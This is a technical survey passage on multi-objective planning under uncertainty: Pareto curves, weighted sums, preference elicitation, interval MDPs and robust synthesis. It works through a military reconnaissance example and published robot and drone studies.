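An operator could almost double the weight on survival, from 0.39 to 0.72, without changing the plan from "standoff then close". Raising the weight to 0.73 switches the plan to "standoff twice", which cuts acquisition by 0.19 and raises survival by about 0.07. Someone who tested small changes to the weights and saw no effect might wrongly conclude that the exact values don't matter.

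In *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in reinforcement learning, where retraining with slightly different weights can produce drastically different behaviour. They also cite evidence that almost all expert practitioners set weights by trial and error, and that weights tuned for one learning algorithm may not suit another.

Plans with similar results can also behave very differently. Mone and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated submarine that looks for treasure and tries to save time. They placed the treasures so that neighbouring policies on the curve send the submarine in opposite directions. If one side of the map were another country's territorial waters, choosing between two policies with nearly equal scores could have serious consequences that neither objective measures.

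The effect of the weights also depends on the units of the objectives. Equal weights on the two probabilities make an image worth one aircraft, and the resulting plan is "standoff then close". If an engineer entered survival as a percentage and acquisition as a fraction, equal weights would make an image worth a hundredth of an aircraft, and the aircraft would stay at base.

A common remedy is to rescale each objective so that its worst value on the curve becomes 0 and its best becomes 1. Acquisition ranges from 0 to 0.972 and survival from 0.784 to 1, so equal weights on the rescaled objectives make an image worth 0.216/0.972, or about 0.22 aircraft. The best plan is then "standoff twice". Rescaling removes the effect of the units, but the value of an image now depends on which plans are available. An operator who gives both goals "equal importance" may not realise that the rescaling has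 already determined how much of an aircraft an image is worth.

### Images gained per aircraft lost

The exchange rates are easier to judge as numbers of images and aircraft. Over a thousand missions, moving along the curve from one corner plan to the next has these expected effects:

| Change of plan | Extra images | Extra aircraft lost | Images per extra aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stay home" to "standoff twice" | 738 | 74 | 10 |
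| "Standoff twice" to "standoff then close" | 190 | 71 | 2.7 |
| "Standoff then close" to "close twice" | 45 | 71 | 0.63 |

Each change costs a little over 70 aircraft, but the first brings 738 images and the last only 45.

Averages over a whole plan hide the trade-off between neighbouring plans. "Close twice" obtains 972 images for 216 lost aircraft, or 4.5 images per aircraft. An operator might accept that average but refuse to lose another 71 aircraft for 45 more images. The operator should compare each plan with its neighbour on the curve, since that is the choice available.

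The number of images that would justify losing an aircraft depends on what the images are for, how soon the unit can replace its aircraft, and what else it needs them for. Anyone who chooses a plan makes this trade-off, even if unknowingly. If a weighted sum describes the operator's priorities, choosing "standoff then close" implies that an image is worth between 0.375 and 1.6 aircraft.

The operator doesn't have to give an exact value, because only the three switching points matter. Two yes-or-no questions are enough to choose the plan. The first is whether 2.7 more images would justify losing one more aircraft. If yes, the second is whether 0.63 of an image would (equivalently, whether one more image would justify losing 1.6 aircraft). If no, the second is whether ten more images would justify losing one more aircraft.

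A survival threshold also implies an exchange rate between aircraft and images, and the same threshold can imply different rates on different missions. Suppose the operator requires a survival probability of 0.9 on both the reconnaissance mission and a second mission where the only choices are a single close pass or staying at base. One more lost aircraft would bring 2.7 more images on the first mission and 4.5 more on the second. If the operator raised the first requirement to 0.91 and lowered the second to 0.89, the expected losses would stay the same, but a thousand pairs of missions would produce about 18 more images.

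This calculation treats all images as equally valuable and all aircraft as interchangeable. If the unit has only two aircraft left, or the second mission's target is unimportant, the operator may have good reason to refuse the swap. A uniform threshold may also be easier to enforce, and easier to justify after an aircraft is lost.

### Asking people for their priorities

A planner can get weights from an operator in several ways, and the resulting weights may differ. In a study described below, Chen, Boggess and colleagues (2021) used four methods with each participant in *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences*. Participants typed in percentages, rated the objectives on a scale, compared the names of the objectives in pairs, and compared pairs of routes that were each best for a single objective.

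Percentages are simple to enter but may be hard to choose. Rating scales can rule out some answers in advance. If an operator rates survival 5 out of 5 and acquisition 1 out of 5, and the software uses the ratings as weights, an image is worth 0.2 aircraft. No pair of ratings on that scale can bring the value below 0.1, so even an operator who gave survival the strongest possible preference would send the aircraft out.

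In a pairwise comparison, the operator compares two objectives and may also state how much more important one is than the other. These ratios can contradict each other. Suppose the operator judges survival 3 times as important as acquisition, and acquisition twice as important as a short flight. Survival should then be 6 times as important as a short flight, but the operator might say 4. The usual method puts the ratios in a matrix and takes the weights from its principal eigenvector, which spreads the inconsistency over all the weights. An image is then worth about 0.382 aircraft, instead of the 0.333 that the consistent answer of 6 would give. If the planner used only the weights for acquisition and survival, the inconsistent answer about flight time would switch the plan from "standoff twice" to "standoff then close".

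Asking an operator to rank objectives by name also leaves out how much of each is at stake. Asked whether survival is more important than acquisition, an operator could sensibly give one answer if survival would rise from 0.5 to 0.9 and another if it would rise from 0.98 to 0.99.

Choosing between complete plans avoids this, but some choices are more informative than others. If the planner shows the best plan for each objective alone, the operator chooses between "stay home" and "close twice". Preferring "close twice" shows only that the operator values an image at more than about 0.22 aircraft, which is consistent with three of the four corner plans. A choice between "standoff twice" and "standoff then close" divides the possibilities more evenly.

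An operator's answers about plans can also conflict. The operator might prefer "standoff then close" to "standoff twice", which implies that an image is worth more than 0.375 aircraft, but also prefer "stay home" to "close twice", which implies that an image is worth less than 0.22 aircraft. No weighted sum fits both answers. The operator may have made a mistake, or may refuse any plan with a survival probability below 0.8. In the second case, the answers are consistent, and the planner should use a threshold instead of a weighted sum.

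### Planning with a range of weights

Because the weights are uncertain, Chen and colleagues replace each one with an interval and look for a set of actions that suits the whole range. The intervals can represent disagreement between elicitation methods, changes of mind, and differences between decision-makers.

Suppose the acquisition weight lies between 0.2 and 0.5, and the survival weight makes up the rest. The method has two stages:

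1. It finds the best plan for each extreme combination of weights and records the lowest and highest value of each objective. The extremes here give "standoff twice" and "standoff then close", so acquisition must lie between 0.7375 and 0.9275, and survival between 0.855 and 0.92625.
2. It uses mixed-integer linear programming to find what Chen and colleagues call a multi-strategy, which lists one or more permitted actions for each state. Every plan that uses only permitted actions must stay within the ranges from the first stage, and the program forbids as few actions as possible.

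The resulting multi-strategy requires a standoff pass first and permits either kind of second pass. If one kind is impossible on the day, the operator or the aircraft can choose the other, which is already approved. Chen and colleagues give the example of a rescue robot that can switch to another permitted road when fire spreads.

The guarantee is limited because a plan can stay within the ranges without being on the Pareto curve. Suppose the acquisition weight could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7. Acquisition could then range from 0.7375 to 0.972, and survival from 0.784 to 0.92625. Two multi-strategies would forbid only two actions each, the fewest possible. The first permits either kind of pass each time, while the second requires a close pass first and then permits anything. The method breaks ties by favouring the multi-strategy whose plans have the narrowest ranges of results, so it would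 select the second.

That multi-strategy permits "close once", which is dominated by "standoff then close", and "close then standoff", which lies below the curve. It forbids "standoff then close", even though that is the best plan for every acquisition weight from 0.27 to 0.61. A list of the three corner plans that are each best for some weight in the interval would serve this operator better, at least when the model is small enough for the list to be readable.

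Chen and colleagues tested the second stage on three families of models. The first was an uncrewed aircraft that watches a road network with the help of a human operator, whose workload and fatigue can reduce performance. The others were scheduling tasks on processors and forming teams of sensing agents. They used a laptop with 16 GB of memory and set a time limit of one hour. These are the results for the largest version of each model:

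| Model | States | Time, narrower intervals | Time, wider intervals | States with a choice of permitted actions (narrower, wider) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed aircraft | 113,901 | 15.3 s | 43.8 s | 1; 5,996 |
| Task scheduling | 57,086 | 132.5 s | 14.6 s | 7,939; 23,605 |
| Team formation | 12,475 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | none found |

Wider intervals left more freedom of action in every case that finished. The smallest of the three models was the only one to exceed the time limit, so the number of states did not predict the running time. A team-formation model with 1,847 states took about two seconds. According to the paper's introduction, the method scales to more than a million states, but the largest model in its results has about 114,000. The running times exclude the first stage, in which the number of weight combinations can grow exponentially with the number of objectives.

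### Did people prefer plans based on their own priorities?

Chen and colleagues also recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants considered a robot that crosses a grid with three goals: a short route, low risk and as many collected packages as possible. Each of the four elicitation methods produced a set of weights for each participant, and the researchers combined these sets into intervals. They do not report how widely the four sets differed.

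On each of three maps, participants first compared a route based on their intervals with an arbitrary route that did not fit those intervals. The researchers told participants that both routes came from their stated preferences. Participants rated each route for accuracy and satisfaction on a five-point scale and chose the one they preferred. They then compared two options that were both based on their preferences: a single route and a multi-strategy, drawn as a map with several possible routes.

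| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Preferred the preference-based route to the arbitrary one | 63% (71%, 59% and 60% on the three maps) |
| Found the multi-strategy more informative than the single route | 71% |
| Were more satisfied with the multi-strategy | 56% |
| Liked the multi-strategy better | 51%, not significant |

Participants also rated the preference-based routes significantly higher for both accuracy and satisfaction.

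The 63% is not very high, given that the alternative was an arbitrary route chosen to conflict with the participant's preferences. People preferred that route in more than a third of comparisons, perhaps because the elicited weights represented their priorities poorly or because the differences were hard to see on a map. The study also doesn't show whether intervals work better than a single set of weights, because no participant saw a route based on a single set, for example the percentages they had typed in.

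The statistical tests treated the answers as 300 independent responses, although each person gave three. The preference for routes based on people's own priorities and the result for informativeness would both still be significant if each participant counted only once. The result for satisfaction with multi-strategies is fragile, since its p-value is 0.038 and a correlation of about 0.07 between the same person's answers would make it non-significant. The participants were not trained operators and had nothing at stake, so the study is weak evidence of how a mission commander would choose.

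### How armed forces already state risk

Military organisations distinguish risk to mission, the chance of failing to achieve the objective, from risk to force, the chance of losing people or equipment. In the reconnaissance example, risk to mission is the chance of missing the image, and risk to force is the chance of losing the aircraft.

The U.S. Army's *ATP 5-19* (2021) gives guidance on managing risk in operations. *The Application of the U.S. Army RM Process Is Broken*, an article on an Army website, quotes its description of risk as the "probability and severity-driven chance of loss". Staff identify each hazard and rate its probability and severity. The Griffon's *Enhance Decision Making* lists the probability ratings as frequent, likely, occasional, seldom or unlikely, and the severity ratings as catastrophic, critical, moderate or negligible. A matrix combines the two ratings into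 a risk level.

The Air Force takes a similar approach. The Department of the Air Force's *Risk Management* (2026) makes compliance with its risk-management instruction mandatory. The Mobility Forum's *Personal and Professional Risk Management* describes an Air Force Safety Center matrix with four levels: low, medium, high and extremely high.

A planner cannot use these ratings directly. It first needs a probability for "seldom" and the period that probability covers. Under "standoff twice", the chance of losing the aircraft is about 7% on one flight, but the chance of losing at least one aircraft over ten flights is about 54%. The same plan could therefore be rated "seldom" by a pilot and "likely" by a squadron commander.

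The levels are also coarse. In the Army's matrix, a catastrophic event counts as high risk whether its probability is occasional or seldom, so one plan could be several times as dangerous as another and have the same rating. A separate U.S. Army article describes a division crossing a river under threat from helicopters, artillery and chemical weapons. The staff's protective measures lower the risk rating from "extremely high" to "high". A commander cannot tell from these two labels how many casualties the measures would prevent, or whether another crossing site would be safer. According to the article, the method works for individual soldiers and for units up to company size, but not at higher levels of command.

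An organisation could attach numbers to the categories, for example by defining acceptable risk to force as a loss probability of at most 0.1 per flight. The matrix would then act as a threshold. Human planners might stay well inside the category, but a program that maximises acquisition would use all of the permitted risk and choose a plan with a survival probability of exactly 0.9.

Even if the matrix used numbers, it would not define how much of one kind of risk to accept in order to reduce the other. If one plan has a medium risk to mission and a high risk to force, and another has the reverse, the ratings alone do not determine which is better. The Strategy Bridge's *Risk Hindered Decision Making*, an opinion article about an earlier edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's risk manual, goes further and calls the two categories fallacies. It argues that the only guidance in the manual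 worth keeping is to "accept no unnecessary risk".

On the reconnaissance mission, that principle rules out the dominated plan, "close once". It doesn't settle the choice between "standoff twice" and "standoff then close", because the second plan can't produce its additional images without the additional risk. The commander still has to decide whether 2.7 images are worth losing an aircraft.

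## Trade-offs found in modelled missions

The reconnaissance mission is small enough to analyse by hand. Researchers have applied the same methods to more detailed models, including a surveillance aircraft that depends on a human operator, a ground robot that can switch off its sensors, and an aircraft that searches for objects. The studies of the surveillance aircraft and the robot computed Pareto curves. The search studies minimised only mission time, but simulations show how this affected the chance of success.

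### A surveillance aircraft and its operator

PRISM's *Human-in-the-Loop UAV Mission Planning* gives the code for a model based on work that Feng, Wiltsche, Humphrey and Topcu published in 2015. An uncrewed aircraft photographs targets at waypoints on a road network. The network has six waypoints, each with eight directions of approach, and nine road points between them. One road point and a few directions of approach lie in restricted operating zones, where flying is dangerous or an adversary is more likely to detect the aircraft. The aircraft starts at waypoint 1 and must also visit waypoints 2 and 6. The two objectives are to finish quickly and to fly as little as possible in restricted zones.

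The model includes a human operator, who analyses an image that the aircraft sends at each waypoint. When the image arrives, the operator's workload is low or high with equal probability, depending on other tasks that the model leaves out, and the workload affects the operator's accuracy. If the analysis fails, the aircraft waits 10 time units and takes another image. After a set number of analyses the operator is tired, and a discount factor reduces accuracy at both workload levels.

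When the operator has a good image, the aircraft flies on, and each step of the flight takes 60 units of time. At waypoints 2, 5 and 6 the operator chooses the next road, with fixed probabilities. The planner makes the other route decisions, including whether to turn back partway along a road. The query asks for the curve of expected time against expected steps in restricted zones:

```
multi(R{"time"}min=? [ C ], R{"ROZ"}min=? [ C ])
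```

The code leaves the operator's accuracy, fatigue and road choices as parameters, and simple values allow a calculation by hand. Suppose the operator never tires and picks each available road with equal probability. If $\bar{a}$ is the average of the accuracies at low and high workload, the expected delay for each good image is

$$D = 10\cdot\frac{1-\bar{a}}{\bar{a}} .$$

This is 2.5 units of time at an average accuracy of 0.8, and 10 units at 0.5. The Pareto curve then has three corners:

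| Plan | Expected steps in restricted zones | Good images needed before flying on | Expected time, accuracy 0.8 | Expected time, accuracy 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoint 6 first, continuing to waypoint 5 if sent that way | 0.54 | 3.2 | 478 | 502 |
| Waypoint 6 first, turning back if sent towards waypoint 5 | 0.5 | 3 | 488 | 510 |
| Waypoint 2 first, turning back until sent towards waypoint 1 | 0 | 6 | 795 | 840 |

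The differences come from the direct road between waypoints 2 and 6, which has a restricted zone at the end nearer waypoint 6. An aircraft leaving waypoint 6 on this road enters the zone immediately, but one leaving waypoint 2 can turn back before reaching it. The slowest plan therefore visits waypoint 2 first and keeps returning there until the operator happens to choose the road to waypoint 1, from which a safe road leads to waypoint 6.

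At an accuracy of 0.8, moving from the middle plan to the slowest one removes half a step in a restricted zone and adds 307.5 units of time, or 615 units per step avoided. Moving from the fastest plan to the middle one adds only about 230 units per step avoided.

The time the slowest plan takes also varies a lot from mission to mission. The aircraft visits waypoint 2 four times on average, but on one mission in ten it needs more than eight visits.

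The zone objective counts flying steps, so it does not measure how dangerous each step is. In the posted code, an aircraft that leaves waypoint 5 in a restricted direction keeps adding to the count until it reaches another waypoint. This raises the fastest plan's figure to 0.54.

### How operator accuracy and fatigue move the curve

Lower accuracy makes every plan slower but doesn't change the number of steps in restricted zones. When the average accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the middle plan takes 22.5 units longer and the slowest plan takes 45 units longer, because the slowest plan needs twice as many good images as the middle one. The extra time needed to avoid one step in a restricted zone rises from 615 to 660 units.

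These changes are small, at about 5% or 6% of the mission time. A failed analysis takes 10 time units and a single flying step takes 60, so even a poor analyst does not delay the aircraft much. The delay would be longer in a mission where the aircraft had to fly a long loop to take another picture.

The slowest plan protects the aircraft best, but it also tires the operator most, and fatigue adds to its delay. With an average accuracy of 0.5, it requires 12 image analyses on average, compared with 6 for the middle plan. The threshold suggested in PRISM is 10 completed tasks, which in the code means that the operator analyses 11 images before the fatigue discount applies. If fatigue halved the operator's accuracy, the average delay per good image would rise from 10 to 30 units.

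The model treats the operator's condition crudely. Workload is set at random for each image, so no plan can lighten it. A tired operator never recovers, so the planner can limit fatigue only by choosing a route that needs fewer images. A model with rest periods or a second analyst might have a different Pareto curve.

The operator's choice of roads has a much larger effect than accuracy. Suppose the operator leaves waypoint 2 by the risky road with probability 0.7 and by each of the other three roads with probability 0.1. At an accuracy of 0.8, the plan that avoids every restricted zone then takes 1,530 units on average, compared with 795 when the operator chooses each road with equal probability. Finding out which roads an operator tends to choose would therefore be more useful here than measuring how well the operator reads images.

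Chen and colleagues reused this kind of model to test their method for planning with uncertain weights, described in the previous section.

### When nobody can predict the operator

An analyst may have no reliable probabilities for the operator's road choices, so PRISM also provides a version of the model as a stochastic game, in which the aircraft and the operator are separate players. At waypoints 2, 5 and 6, there is a given probability $d$ that the operator lets the aircraft choose the road. Otherwise the operator picks any road, and the model assigns no probabilities to that choice.

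Each point on the Pareto curve for the game represents a guaranteed pair of bounds, one on expected time and one on expected steps in restricted zones. The aircraft must have a policy that stays within both bounds whatever the operator does, even if the operator tries to spoil the mission.

The plan that waits at waypoint 2 illustrates the effect. Its guaranteed expected time until the aircraft has visited all three waypoints is

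$$300 + \frac{120}{d} + D\left(2+\frac{1}{d}\right).$$

At an accuracy of 0.8, the time is 550 units if the operator delegates half the time and 1,530 units if the operator delegates a tenth of the time. With $d = 0.25$ it is 795 units, the same as for an operator who chooses among four roads at random. If the operator never delegates, the aircraft is not guaranteed to finish, because the operator can keep sending it along roads that lead back to places it has already visited.

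A real operator is unlikely to behave like this, so the guarantees may be far too pessimistic for choosing a plan. They are more useful for deciding how much control over the route to give the operator. The formula shows that delegating even a quarter of the road choices limits the delay to a few hundred units.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues reproduce results from the 2015 game analysis that show how the trade-off between mission time and entering restricted zones changes with operator accuracy. The published curves use different parameter values from those used here, so the figures calculated here are not points on those curves.

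The fatigue rule in the posted game is also worth checking before reuse, because it presumably contains a typing error. When a tired operator with a high workload analyses an image, the code records a good image for both possible outcomes, so fatigue helps the mission. The first version of the model records a bad image for one of the outcomes. It is unclear whether the error affected any published result.

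### A robot that can switch off its sensors

*Resource-Performance Trade-off Analysis for Mobile Robot Design* (Lahijanian, Svorenova and colleagues, 2016) considers a wheeled robot that follows a fixed series of waypoints. The three objectives are a high probability of reaching a target, a low probability of collision and low energy use. The robot can locate itself accurately with a camera and image-processing software, which together draw 8 watts. It can also rely on odometry, which estimates its position from its own movement. Odometry uses almost no energy, but its errors could take the robot into an obstacle or past the target. Before each waypoint, the planner decides whether to use accurate localisation. Turning it back on takes 5 seconds and 40 joules.

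The robot's position and speed vary continuously and it can only estimate them, so Lahijanian and colleagues had to turn the problem into an MDP with finitely many states. When accurate localisation is on, the controller lets the robot settle at each waypoint until the uncertainty about its position has a known form. The planner can then ignore what happened earlier, so a state only has to record the current waypoint and the last waypoint at which the robot located itself accurately.

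For a route with $n$ waypoints, the model has

$$\frac{(n+2)(n+1)}{2}+3$$

states, while a model that remembered the whole sequence of decisions would grow exponentially with $n$. A route of 26 waypoints through open space needs only 381 states. One of 39 waypoints that winds around obstacles needs 823.

On the open route, the Pareto curve has two corners, which can be compared with the usual practice of leaving localisation on:

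| Schedule | Probability of arrival | Probability of collision | Total energy (joules) | Energy for localisation (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | 1 | 0 | 21,790 | 3,486 |
| On only where needed | 1 | 0 | 5,243 | 177 |
| Always off | 0.864 | 0 | 4,502 | 0 |

Leaving localisation on is dominated by the selective schedule, which has the same probabilities and uses 76% less energy. Between the two corners, an extra 741 joules raises the probability of arrival by 0.136, which is about 54 joules per percentage point. The collision probability is zero throughout, so on this route the designer only has to weigh energy use against the probability of arrival.

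Most of the 76% saving comes from the robot finishing sooner, not from the power saved by switching localisation off. Localisation accounts for only 16% of the energy in the always-on schedule. The rest of the robot draws 42 watts whenever it is running, so the energy figures imply that it takes about 436 seconds with localisation always on and 107 seconds with it always off. Most of the extra time comes from settling at each waypoint. A robot that could keep localisation on and still finish in 107 seconds would use about 5,400 joules, barely more than the selective schedule.

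On the other two routes, one between narrow obstacles and one winding around them, the designer can save energy by accepting a higher risk of collision. Accepting a collision probability of 0.03 and an arrival probability of 0.97 saves 73% to 75% of the energy on each route compared with always-on localisation. The schedule uses accurate localisation at only two places, one very close to an obstacle and one just before the target. A designer who cannot accept that risk can set a limit on collision probability, for example 0.01, and consider only the part of the curve that meets it.

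Lahijanian and colleagues simulated 500 runs for each of two schedules on every route. Average results were within 3% of the predictions for all three objectives. This is close agreement for energy or arrival, but may be much weaker for collisions. If the 3% means percentage points, a predicted collision rate of 3% could match a simulated rate anywhere from zero to 6%. The simulations also test the conversion to an MDP better than they test the assumptions about noise, because the simulated robot has the same kind of noise as the model.

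The study also used the method to choose a computer for a robot. Before buying the hardware, a designer can use the curve to compare how much performance each level of computing power would allow.

### Search missions that minimise time alone

Giaquinta, Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Strategy Synthesis for Autonomous Agents using PRISM* (2018), modelled an aircraft that searches a grid for objects, takes them to a depot and returns to base to recharge. They based the mission on a small indoor flight laboratory at the University of Glasgow. In one model, they compared a fixed rule, which sends the aircraft to recharge when its battery falls below a threshold, with the recharging policy that minimises expected mission time.

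The optimised policy tends to recharge when the aircraft is already near the base. In all six layouts that Giaquinta and colleagues report, it was faster than the fixed rule and more likely to succeed. In one layout, it reduced the expected time from 285.8 to 138.0 and raised the probability of success from 0.949 to 0.975. The optimised policy therefore dominated the fixed rule on these two objectives, and the operator did not have to trade one for the other. Objectives that seem likely to conflict may improve together when the existing plan is inefficient.

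A later simulation, reported in *Collaborative Models for Autonomous Systems Controller Synthesis* (2020), had a different result. Fraser, Giaquinta and colleagues took the search path and recharging policy with the shortest expected time and tested them in a detailed simulation of a quadcopter that had to find three objects on a 5-by-5 grid. They compared this method with a fixed search pattern, simulating 4,000 missions for each.

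| Search method | Success rate | Average mission time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 69.7% | 178.4 |
| Optimised search only | 63.3% | 139.1 |
| Optimised search, reverting to the pattern if it has no instructions | about 67.2% | 139.1 |

The paper also gives 63.3% for the last method, but this seems to be a mistake. The failure rates in the same table add up to 32.8%. The optimised search ran out of instructions on 332 missions, and the paper reports that the aircraft still completed 47% of those after reverting to the pattern. Both figures imply a success rate of about 67.2%.

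An operator could reasonably prefer either method. If the aircraft can search only once, the fixed pattern is more likely to succeed. If it can fly one mission after another, the optimised search produces more successes, about 16 per hour of flying compared with 14. Reverting to the fixed pattern raises the rate to about 17.

The abstract model used for planning left out many of the faults in the detailed simulation. Fraser and colleagues also reduced the policy's instructions from about 400 million states to about 4,000 to make it practical to store, keeping only the states the aircraft could reach if it followed the plan in the abstract model. On 8.3% of missions, a fault took the aircraft to a state with no instructions. A more complete policy might recover some of the lost successes without taking longer, so the lower success rate should not be read as a necessary result of faster missions.

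Fraser and colleagues found a similar pattern on a 10 by 10 grid, for which they reused policies computed for smaller areas. The average time fell from 531.6 to 380.8 seconds with the optimised search alone, and the success rate fell from 63.5% to 58.2%.

Both papers propose multi-objective queries as a next step, for example minimising mission time while limiting power consumption and failures. Such a query would limit failures only if the model included the faults that cause them. Computing time would also be a problem. The model for a single aircraft looking for two objects on a 6 by 4 grid has about 150 million states, and PRISM took almost nine minutes to minimise the expected time. The largest model, with two aircraft on a 5 by 4 grid, has 1.2 billion states and took 10.6 hours. If a weighted-sum search needed seven rounds, as it did for the reconnaissance mission, and each round took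 10.6 hours, computing the Pareto curve would take about three days.

### Evidence from real vehicles

Very little of this evidence comes from vehicles in the field. Giaquinta and colleagues analysed models, and Fraser and colleagues tested their policies in simulation. The icy-world lander discussed earlier was also a model, and the 2026 work on learned Pareto curves used simulated robots. Lahijanian and colleagues did drive a commercially available planetary rover with schedules from their method, and describe the results as encouraging.

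Field tests can reveal large differences without many runs. If a schedule reaches its target with probability 0.864, twenty drives have about a 95% chance of including at least one failure. With a collision probability of 0.03, it would take about a hundred drives to have the same chance of seeing at least one collision. Checking a whole Pareto curve would mean repeating the test at several points, and any crash would do real damage.

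Fraser and colleagues recall that Alice, the California Institute of Technology's driverless car, was disqualified from a 2007 competition because of a problem that thousands of hours of simulation and more than 3,000 miles of driving had not revealed. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues explain how such problems can arise when components that work separately are combined. In their example, a car has to make a sharp turn near a concrete barrier, but its steering controller limits how fast the wheels can turn at low speed. The car drifts towards the barrier, so the safety system slows it down, which restricts the steering even more. The car can then become stuck in the middle of an intersection. A planning model that treats the turn as a single action has no state for this outcome, so a Pareto curve computed from that model would omit the risk.

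## When the probabilities are wrong

A Pareto curve is exact only for the model used to compute it. The curves so far assume that the aircraft survives a close pass with probability 0.8. If the true figure is 0.7, "standoff then close" brings the aircraft home with probability 0.8075 instead of 0.855. The answer to the query for acquisition of at least 0.9 and survival of at least 0.85 is then no, because acquisition can reach only about 0.86 if survival must be at least 0.85.

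| Survival of a close pass | Survival under "standoff then close" | Best acquisition with survival of at least 0.85 | Aircraft lost per extra image, "standoff twice" to "standoff then close" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9025 | 0.981 | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | 0.855 | 0.931 | 0.375 |
| 0.7 | 0.8075 | 0.860 | 0.625 |

The best plan changes too. An operator who values an image half as much as an aircraft should fly "close twice" if the figure is 0.9, "standoff then close" if it is 0.8, and "standoff twice" if it is 0.7.

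A program can find such dependencies without recomputing the curve for every value. In parametric model checking, which Kwiatkowska and colleagues survey, the user leaves a probability as a symbol and the program returns a formula. If $s$ is the survival probability of a close pass, survival under "standoff then close" is $0.475 + 0.475s$. An error of 0.01 in $s$ changes the result by about half as much, because the aircraft makes the close pass on fewer than half of its missions. The margin is still small. This plan misses the 0.85 requirement once $s$ drops below 0.79, and below about 0.76 no policy meets both bounds.

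### Planning for a range of probabilities

An interval MDP replaces each transition probability with a lower and an upper limit. An imaginary opponent, called nature, picks the actual probabilities within those limits. Hahn, Hashemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-objective Robust Strategy Synthesis for Interval Markov Decision Processes*, let nature see the mission so far and the action just chosen before it picks. A policy $\sigma$ robustly meets a set of bounds if it meets each one whatever nature $\pi$ does:

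$$\min_{\pi}\Pr^{\sigma,\pi}(\Diamond T_i)\;\geq\;p_i \quad\text{for every } i.$$

The robust Pareto curve is the Pareto curve of the values that policies can guarantee in this sense.

Suppose the survival probability of a close pass could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9. The lowest value is the worst for both goals, because a lost aircraft cannot make a second pass. The robust curve is therefore the ordinary curve for 0.7.

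Planning for the worst case can also create a trade-off that doesn't appear when planning with averages. In an example from Hahn and colleagues, one action earns a reward of 3 and reaches a target with a probability between 1/3 and 2/3. Another earns 1 and reaches the target with a probability between 2/5 and 3/5. Both ranges have a midpoint of 1/2, so a planner that used midpoints would always take the first action. But the second action guarantees a probability of at least 2/5 and the first only 1/3, so an operator who needs a guarantee above 1/3 has to give up some reward.

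To compute the curve, Hahn and colleagues keep the weighted-sum algorithm and add a minimisation to each step of value iteration:

$$x_s \;\leftarrow\; \max_{a}\Big(\sum_i w_i\, r_i(s,a) \;+\; \min_{h}\sum_{s'} h(s')\,x_{s'}\Big),$$

where $h$ ranges over the probability distributions that the intervals allow. Each round takes polynomial time, but the number of rounds can grow exponentially. The problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The intervals are not to blame for that, since the proof uses intervals of zero width and relies on the number of goals.

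In one test, a simulated robot with noisy motion, modelled with 204 states, had to reach a target without hitting obstacles or travelling far. Hahn and colleagues picked three points on the robust curve, with arrival probabilities of at least 0.95, 0.90 and 0.66 and expected distances of at most 50, 45 and 25 steps. The first plan took a long route through open space, the third went through a narrow passage, and the second chose between the two kinds of route at random. Results from 500 simulated runs of each plan were consistent with the bounds. The intervals in this test covered the robot's unknown position within each grid cell, and the researchers could calculate them from the motion model. The test is therefore little evidence of how well the method works when intervals stand for missing data. *Interval Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Objectives*, the 2019 journal version of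 the work, does consider missing knowledge, and lists sensor noise and statistical estimation among the reasons exact probabilities are impossible to obtain.

Probability intervals cannot represent an outcome that the model leaves out. Hahn and colleagues require every lower limit to be above zero, so the odds of the listed outcomes can vary, but no outcome can be added or removed.

### When separate intervals are too loose

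An interval MDP has a range for each transition, not for the survival probability behind them. If survival of a close pass lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and the chance of an image is 0.9, the four outcomes have these ranges:

| Outcome of a close pass | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Image, aircraft survives | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Image, aircraft lost | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| No image, aircraft survives | 0.07 | 0.09 |
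| No image, aircraft lost | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Nature may combine any four values that add up to 1. With 0.63, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.03, the chance of an image falls to 0.88, although the figure of 0.9 was treated as known. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) addresses this by learning the shared causes instead of each transition separately. The exact problem is then very hard to solve, so the paper offers several simplifications that are faster to solve but give looser estimates. All of them keep the guarantee, and on standard test problems their estimates were still substantially tighter than those from separate intervals.

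The same example exposes a weakness in the 2017 algorithm. It finds nature's worst choice for the weighted sum, then reports every goal's value under that choice. For a single close pass, nature can push acquisition down to 0.88 or survival down to 0.7, but not both at once, and the two never add up to less than 1.6. The algorithm could therefore report 0.9 and 0.7, when the guaranteed values are 0.88 and 0.7. Its "no" answers are still valid, but a user who gets a "yes" should compute the chosen plan's worst case for each goal separately.

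Some planners do not compute the curve. In *Policy Synthesis for Interval MDPs via Polyhedral Lyapunov Functions*, Monir and Soudjani (2026) start from a target value for each objective and look for a policy whose values stay close to all the targets, whatever the transition probabilities are within their intervals. They treat value iteration as a physical system whose error changes at each step, and construct a region around the targets that the error is drawn into. Any policy qualifies if the region is large enough, so a result is more useful when the region is small. The method is designed for discounted rewards, and they tested it on models of a recycling robot and an electric vehicle battery. It avoids a heavy computation, but an operator who gets only a plan near 0.9 and 0.85 does not learn how much of the other objective they would have to give up for a slightly higher chance of survival.

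### The price of caution

Suppose the operator requires a survival probability of at least 0.85, even if the chance of surviving a close pass is as low as 0.7. The best plan is to use "standoff then close" with probability 0.64 and "standoff twice" otherwise. If the chance of surviving a close pass is actually 0.8, this plan acquires the image with probability 0.86 and the aircraft survives with probability 0.88. A plan based on the true figure could have achieved 0.931 and 0.85. Over a thousand missions, the precaution forgoes about 71 images and saves about 30 aircraft.

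That sacrifice is small, because the cautious plan is still on the curve for 0.8. In a long mission, the worst case can include the worst value at every step, so the guarantee may describe a run of bad luck that nobody expects. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) calls worst-case analysis overly pessimistic because it assumes that the environment is an adversary. It points to methods that consider only a quantile of the possible models and optimise the average over those. These methods need some measure of how likely each model is, which an interval does not provide.

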